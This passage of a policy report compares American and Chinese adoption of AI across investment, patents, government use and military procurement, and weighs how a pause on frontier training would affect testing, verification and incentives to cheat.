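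A rise of 2.1% of GDP over four years adds about half a percentage point a year to spending. Its effect on American output is smaller because GDP excludes imports. If a server costs $100 and $70 of that pays for chips and parts from Asia, the purchase adds only $30 to American GDP. The other $70 adds to output in other countries, including China to some extent. Chinese exports of integrated circuits rose by 88.7% in the first half of 2026 and exports of electronic components by 62.6%, and Xinhua links both increases to demand for AI.

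AI use has probably contributed much less than investment so far, since few firms report any gain in productivity. But if the executives' forecasts for the next three years are right, AI will add nearly half a percentage point a year to their firms' productivity, about as much as the hardware boom has added to spending.

Lu Ting, chief China economist at the bank Nomura, explained in June why AI is boosting China's economy less than America's. *AI has boosted the US economy* (Ji, 2026) reports his estimate that China invests a little over 1 trillion yuan a year in AI, about a third of the American level relative to the size of the economy. He said American companies can raise money more easily, and Chinese companies that want to buy advanced chips in bulk often can't because other countries won't sell them. China's AI investment is also far smaller than its property investment was in the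 2010s, so it can't make up for the collapse in property.

Lu also said that AI drives about half of the American economy. That can't be literally true, since the whole rise in hardware investment is about 2% of GDP. He may have meant half of the economy's growth, which is more plausible if one counts the extra consumer spending caused by rising AI share prices.

These differences show that American companies are spending more on the capacity to run AI, and that the spending itself counts as growth, without showing that American firms are better at using AI. If investors cut back during a pause because no better models were coming, the United States would lose more growth than China even if every American firm kept using AI as before.

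### Where AI inventors work

Patents are another way to track how knowledge about AI spreads within each country. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model trained on patents that experts labelled by hand to identify AI patents among those granted in the United States from 1976 to 2023 and in China from 2010 to 2023. In tests, 97.0% of the patents the model labelled as AI were AI patents, and it found 91.3% of all the AI patents. The corresponding figures for the US Patent and Trademark Office's own model were 40.5% and 37.5%, so earlier studies that relied on that model had much poorer data.

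China has overtaken the United States in AI patents per year. Most AI inventors in both countries work in a few major centres. In China, though, patenting has spread quickly from the early hubs to many other cities, while in the United States it has stayed close to them. Large private companies such as IBM, Microsoft and Google dominate American AI patents. Universities and state-owned firms play a larger role in China.

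Fang and colleagues find that Chinese companies and universities often cite each other's AI patents, which goes against Ding's low ranking of China on links between universities and businesses. They also find that private Chinese firms are more likely to cite patents from universities, research institutes and state-owned firms than from other private firms. In the United States, most citations of university patents come from other academics. Citations would miss other ways American professors and companies work together, such as consulting and start-ups.

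Patents, however, record invention rather than use. A hospital in Ohio that rents a diagnostic model from a cloud company files no patent, and a university in a smaller Chinese city may patent an algorithm that no business adopts. American AI invention could stay in Silicon Valley and Seattle even if every US county used the results. The data also end in 2023, when most firms in both countries had barely begun to use language models. The study is good evidence that more Chinese cities now have people who understand AI well enough to invent with it. Such people should help local firms adopt AI, but nobody has shown this from these data.

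### Which country is ahead

| Measure | Ahead on current figures | How sure one can be |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people who have used generative AI | China | Almost certain |
| Share of people who have used it | Unclear | CNNIC's high figure and Microsoft's low one for China point in opposite directions |
| Use at work | Probably the United States | Low to moderate; the questions differ a good deal |
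| Use by larger firms | Roughly level | Low; the Chinese figure covers only manufacturers |
| AI investment relative to GDP | United States | High |
| Gains in productivity from use | Unclear | American gains look small so far; Chinese evidence is mostly examples |
| Spread of AI patenting between cities | China | High up to 2023, but only for invention |

These figures don't support JPMorganChase's view that America builds models while China deploys them, at least not as a description of results. China's policies and its hundreds of millions of users make its emphasis on deployment clear, but it is unclear whether China leads in business use.

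The uncertainty is large enough to change what one should expect from a pause. In the earlier invented example, country B had weaker models but faster adoption. It started with 20% of its people using AI and led from year 2.6 to year 5.1. If B starts at 30% instead, it leads from about year 0.2 to year 5.7, and if it starts at 15%, it never leads. CNNIC's and Microsoft's figures for China in mid-2025 were further apart than these 15% and 30% starting points.

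## Adoption by governments and armed forces

Surveys of firms and office workers are a poor guide to how armies adopt AI, because an army has no customers to lose if it adopts AI slowly and may not find out for years whether a new system works in war. Political scientists have two main explanations for why some armed forces adopt new technology much sooner than others. One is based on what happens inside a military, and the other on the civilian economy around it.

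### Money and organisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania argues that to adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations to suit. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. The state needs less money when civilian buyers share the cost of development. Reorganising is harder when the innovation changes what a force sees as its main job or threatens its highest-status officers.

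Aircraft carriers are his best-known example. The Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918, but its admirals had made their careers in battleships and mostly wanted aircraft to spot targets for the big guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships, and they turned the carrier into a mobile airfield that could strike on its own. The Soviet Union later tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

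In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz applied the theory to AI. He expected the American military to accept Project Maven, which uses image recognition to analyse drone video, because it saves work and threatens nobody's career. He blamed bureaucratic resistance for the military's decision not to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. He said the Air Force, which fighter pilots dominate, had also hesitated over drones.

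Horowitz also pointed out that training an algorithm takes far more computing than running it. If models stopped improving, money would matter less for paperwork, translation and analysis, because any army could download an open-weight model and run it on a modest number of servers. But drones, sensors and ammunition would cost as much as before. The difference between two rich countries would then depend largely on which could reorganise its forces.

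He left open whether AI would help the leading military power keep its lead. If military AI stays close to civilian AI, it should spread quickly and give the first country to use it little lasting advantage. Rivals will find the most important uses harder to copy if those come out of secret military research. A halt on large training runs would hardly affect that research, because many specialised models, such as one that recognises ships in radar images, are small enough to train well below the limits that Scher and colleagues propose.

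### How armies adopted electricity

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) extends Ding's theory of diffusion to armed forces. It argues that a general-purpose technology changes a military through many separate uses, mostly after a long delay, and partly by making the country's factories more productive. It also proposes an "industrial dependency hypothesis" that the advantage goes to armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology.

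Their main case is electricity. In the late nineteenth century, popular writers expected electric rays that would destroy whole armies. Navies and armies instead got searchlights, guns that a central controller could fire together, and above all better communications. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 electrical and mechanical devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military use.

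Armed forces took decades to adopt radio. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy took about fifteen years to integrate radio into its operations, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Horowitz would explain that delay in the same way.

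Electricity's effect on factories may have mattered as much to armed forces as any electrical device. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and its factories were making 30,000 a year by the end. Ding and Dafoe credit cheap electricity with making such increases possible, though a government fighting for survival would have built many more aircraft anyway.

They compare Britain with Russia to test the industrial dependency hypothesis. The Russian military tried hard to electrify. It paid for research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than any other customer in the country. It made good electric mines, and in 1904 it jammed Japanese radio. Yet at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Russians lacked the equipment and skill to encrypt their marching orders, so the Germans could read them. The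 Germans captured 100,000 men. Russian industry depended on foreign transformers and measuring instruments, and could not replace them when the war cut off imports.

Russia's failure with electricity might also be explained by its being poorer than Britain in general, or by its officers, who may have been more conservative. If so, Russia should have fallen just as far behind in submarines, a narrower technology, but Ding and Dafoe find that it came much closer to matching Britain there. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Russian submarines depended on German diesel-electric engines and also suffered when the war cut off that supply. Ding and Dafoe accept that one case can support only limited generalisation.

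### Frozen models under the two theories

If AI takes as long as electricity did, Ding and Dafoe would expect its largest military effects around the 2050s, though they say adoption may be faster now. On that timetable, a pause of two or three years would end long before either country's military had changed much. A longer pause would help the country with more engineers who can adapt existing models, much as it would in the civilian economy.

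They also reject the idea that civilian technology quickly evens out military power. Buying one dynamo did not electrify an army, and by the same reasoning, an army that downloads DeepSeek has not meaningfully adopted AI. Horowitz agrees that obtaining the technology is the easy part, but he would look first at promotion rules and budgets to judge whether a military can adopt it. He worries that the United States could repeat the experience of the Royal Navy, which pioneered the aircraft carrier but fell behind other navies in using it.

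Neither country clearly has the stronger industrial base for military AI. American companies have better models and more computing power, while China has far more factories. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China's open models and manufacturing strength reinforce each other, because free models make it cheap to put AI into factories, logistics and robots. If so, China could gain most in mass-producing drones.

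An army also needs to use civilian industry's knowledge. In a working paper, Ding compares how far military and civilian industries in the United States and China share research, know-how, facilities and finance, and finds China well behind. Many American policymakers believe instead that China is better at this because of its policy of "military-civil fusion", which encourages civilian firms to work for the armed forces.

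Ding's case for emphasizing diffusion is weaker for military power than for economic growth. He told the senators that measures of innovation may be the better guide to some subjects, including military power, though he added that a military can be the first to field an advanced system and still take a long time to spread it through its branches.

### The Pentagon's models and suppliers

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In its January 2026 AI strategy, it told officials to make new commercial models available to users within 30 days of public release. This goal would have no purpose during a pause, because better models would no longer arrive every few months. Officials could instead spend their time fitting one set of models into the work of individual units.

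Commercial suppliers can also set conditions on how the Pentagon uses their products. Anthropic wanted to rule out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The government still continued to work with the industry. By September, according to Leicht and Singer, American AI companies had become central partners in national security, and Anthropic's models were among those the government was using.

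The dispute complicates the industrial dependency hypothesis. A strong civilian industry helps a military only if the two can agree on terms. Agreement matters more with closed models, because the developer usually controls access. During a pause, the Pentagon could still switch to another American company's existing model, but it could not wait for a rival to train a better one.

The largest change the Pentagon has planned is an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to bring the armed services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command in initial operation by 1 October.

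Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. If it doesn't, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo. The command is therefore still a plan, and "initial operation" will mean that a headquarters has begun work, not that units across the force are using autonomous drones well.

Still, the plan deals with the obstacles that Horowitz considers most important. The memo directs the services to create career fields for robotics, which would give officers a way to advance without flying a fighter or commanding a ship. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own component of the command. The Army has begun with an order of 1 October that directs its vice chief of staff to establish a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, as Scanlon (2026)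 describes in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*. Service components could spread the new skills more widely, or they could let existing branches keep control of the drones and use them much as before.

These drones need reliable navigation, image recognition and cheap parts. Few would need a frontier model, so a pause would barely slow the programme.

### What the Chinese military is trying to buy

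Chinese doctrine describes the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) as a progression from machinery to digital networks and then to "intelligentised" warfare, which uses AI and other new technologies. The aim is to collect a great deal of data, find the weak points in an enemy's communications, sensors and command systems, and strike them quickly.

The best evidence about how the PLA is pursuing military AI comes from its public requests for bids. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. The researchers identified the requests using keywords and a language model, then read a large share by hand. They found requests for tools to track ships, detect submarines, create fake videos and choose targets. In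 one, the PLA wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

Most of the requests had small budgets, and many had deadlines only three to six months away, which suggests they were for experiments. None concerned a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the projects worked or whether any unit adopted the results. The collection also excludes classified purchases, so it could overstate the share of cheap trials in the PLA's AI programme.

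More recent notices name particular language models. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens in six months that sought tools based on DeepSeek. These are a tiny share of the notices on a procurement site that posts around 25,000 a day, but they show which model military buyers preferred. Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters had seen a dozen tenders in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

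By 2026 military buyers wanted a wider choice. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises records that two committees of the US House of Representatives collected:

- In October 2024 the PLA wanted Zhipu's GLM models on an office network.
- In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that could support both Qwen and DeepSeek.
- In May it asked for comments on a project to run DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on an internal network with no internet access.
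- In July it wanted DeepSeek or Qwen for medical records, and DeepSeek for a cyber training range where it would support "intelligent attack".

The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. But the May project suggests that at least some buyers want software that works with several models, so they can replace one with another.

Because these models are open-weight, their developers cannot withdraw them from the PLA after a disagreement, the way an American company might withdraw a closed model from the Pentagon. Some Chinese military analysts recognise that openness also creates a risk, because an American team can download the same models and look for inputs that confuse them. Some weaknesses would probably remain in the PLA's versions even after fine-tuning. During a halt, the United States could exploit them for longer, because the PLA could not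 replace the model with a new one.

Direct evidence of use is limited. FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) cites a *South China Morning Post* report that the PLA had begun to use DeepSeek in non-combat roles by March 2025. A senior aircraft designer who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters also said that his team was using DeepSeek for research. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judges that the PLA has "likely procured" generative AI for intelligence work.

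### Doubts inside the PLA

Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Supporters say it needs little computing power and can run on Chinese chips. Others report erratic response times and tests too small to support firm conclusions. Cheung and Lau cite one complaint that the V3 model sometimes produced overly aggressive target assignments.

Some of this research is doubtful. Experts at an artillery academy reportedly recommended V3 over R1 for small drones because V3 is more compact, but DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and the two have the same number of parameters. The experts may have meant that R1 needs more computing for each answer, because it writes out long chains of reasoning. Neither full-sized model would fit on a small drone.

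According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA wants AI that supports decisions partly because it does not trust its officers' judgement. That gives it a stronger motive to adopt such AI than most armed forces have, and Horowitz likewise expected autocracies to be attracted to relying less on people. But his theory also implies that officers will resist a system meant to make up for their weaknesses. The PLA's newspaper has long assured readers that AI cannot replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, suspects the PLA may no longer be able to keep that promise.

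Evidence on suppliers is also mixed. In a CSET study of AI contracts in general, eleven of the fifteen leading contract winners were state-owned firms or research institutions with defence ties. Cheung and Lau found that private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools. These findings are compatible because DeepSeek contracts are a small and recent part of the total. The PLA seems to buy language models from newer firms while still buying most of its AI from established suppliers.

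A pause could ease the PLA's shortages of advanced chips and training data. Its requests include advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD, so an agreement that made chip sales to China easier would probably help military users too, unless inspectors could keep the chips in civilian hands. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents in which Chinese military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models to train their own systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). A pause would leave those American models in service and would probably still allow small training runs on their outputs.

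### Requests, plans and working systems

| Programme | Country | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| Maven's analysis of images | United States | In use |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | United States | Plan; initial operation due by October 2027 |
| Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command | United States | Order to establish it, October 2026 |
| DeepSeek for non-combat work | China | Press report of use, March 2025 |
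| DeepSeek in aircraft research | China | A designer's account of his own team |
| Control of more than 80 aircraft at once | China | Request for bids, 2023 or 2024 |
| DeepSeek in a cyber training range | China | Procurement notice, July 2026 |
| Unmanned vehicles and combat aircraft | China | On parade, September 2025 |

The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes land, sea and air drones at the parade, including aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets. The parade shows that China can build these machines, but not that they can steer themselves, because a remote operator could steer the same vehicles. Horowitz makes this point about the American Reaper drone, which would look the same from outside if an algorithm flew it.

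The United States probably has more experience with AI in regular military use, since Maven was already under way in 2018, though China may be running more small trials. Probasco and colleagues warn that better American models don't guarantee that the American military will adopt AI faster. Nothing in the public record contradicts them or shows that the PLA is ahead. The two countries also differ in secrecy. American journalists can follow a new command through Congress, while much of what outsiders know about the PLA comes from notices that it chose to publish.

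### Civil servants and police

American agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that eleven agencies listed 1,110 uses in 2024, up from 571 in 2023. Generative AI accounted for 282 of them, up from 32. These counts are only a rough measure of adoption, because an entry can describe a project still in development, and a tool that transcribes meetings counts as much as one that helps decide who receives a benefit.

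The evidence from China consists more of announcements and pilot projects. In February 2025, for example, Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 "digital employees" based on DeepSeek to help with tasks such as checking official documents. The AI Plus programme aims, among other things, to put AI into government, so local officials have good reason to advertise what they do.

According to Cheung and Lau, police forces are trying DeepSeek for analysing video of faces, vehicles and crowds, combining case files and writing incident reports. Most of these uses are still pilots. Local police work relies on large numbers of people, and officers mostly use the model for drafting and other basic tasks. Their source for this is a 2024 book, written before DeepSeek became popular, so the claim about drafting is weaker than it first appears.

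These records don't show which government uses AI more, because no Chinese count corresponds to the American inventories. They suggest that most current uses would continue with little difficulty during a pause, since existing models can summarise a file or draft a letter. A tax office that wants to do more has to connect old databases, decide who may see which records and settle who is responsible for mistakes. China's central government can order local offices to try a model, which should help them get started. It is less clear that an order helps with the other work, since an office can comply by installing a chatbot that hardly anyone uses.

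### Could a pause cover military use?

The main proposals for a pause would let armed forces keep using their existing models, and an agreement restricting that use would be hard to verify. Inspectors can look for the large clusters that frontier training requires, but they have no similar way to tell whether a server in a command post is summarising medical records or choosing targets. The PLA, for example, plans to run four families of models on an isolated network, where even the developers would not see what users asked.

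Governments could still promise to avoid particular uses. Probasco and colleagues think Washington and Beijing are unlikely to reach a binding agreement on AI that supports military decisions, but they think talks could lead to shared norms and minimum technical standards. A pause might make such talks easier, because both sides would be discussing systems that were not about to change.

### Why wider military use might weaken restraint

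Wider military adoption of AI during the pause would raise the reward for breaking it, because an army that already relies on AI could gain more from a secretly trained model. Suppose that one country breaks the agreement and the other finds out a year after the new model is ready. If the first country's army needs eighteen months to install the model, it gains no advantage before the other country finds out. If it already runs AI throughout its forces, with software that accepts any model, it might need only two months and then have ten months of advantage.

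Fear of such a move could be enough to end an agreement. Each government would know that the other could upgrade quickly, and neither would have full access to the other's military sites. Either might then prepare its own training run as insurance, which would look to the other like a plan to cheat.

AI could also make a crisis worse. The PLA has sought systems that analyse news, social media and business data to forecast political events and recommend responses. Probasco and colleagues warn that relying too much on such systems could lead to miscalculation and escalation, and that the United States may have to rethink how it signals to China. During a pause, such a system might wrongly flag a new data centre or an unusual chip order as evidence of cheating.

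The danger may be smaller than this. Wider adoption also gives an army more to gain without cheating, because it can keep improving its tactics, training and software around the models it has. And both theories of adoption imply that armies will take a long time to become able to replace a model throughout their forces in two months. Slow adoption would therefore make cheating less rewarding for the first few years of a pause.

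### Time for testing

Slower change in models would also give armed forces time to find out when their systems fail. Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that software contributes to military accidents because of decisions made years earlier, when contractors developed it with too little input from its users. His cases include the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and the Patriot missile batteries that hit friendly aircraft in 2003.

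A simple calculation shows why time matters. If a system fails dangerously with probability *p* in each trial, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To be 95% confident that the chance of a dangerous failure in any one trial is below one in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without one. At 100 realistic trials a week, that takes 30 weeks. If a new model replaces the old one every 26 weeks, and testers have to start again each time, they never finish. During a pause they would finish, and the result would hold as long as the model and the software around it stayed the same.

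Real testing is harder than in this calculation because an enemy looks for unusual situations in which a system fails, so trials that resemble past battles can give too much confidence. On the other hand, testers may be able to reuse some results from an older model, which would make rapid replacement less of a problem than calculated. Still, Chinese researchers' complaint about small tests suggests that lack of testing is already a practical difficulty, and American forces that receive each new model within 30 days would face it too.

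Testing would also reduce the reward for cheating. In the earlier example, an army that spent seven months testing its new model before using it would have three months of advantage left instead of ten. A government willing to break a treaty might skip the tests, but it would be trusting an unfamiliar model with its weapons.

A pause would give armed forces time to test existing models, but they could just as easily use it to put those models into more weapons, especially if each feared that the other was doing so. Whether military adoption made a pause less stable would therefore depend a good deal on whether commanders insisted on testing before wider use, and on whether the two governments could give each other some evidence of that testing.
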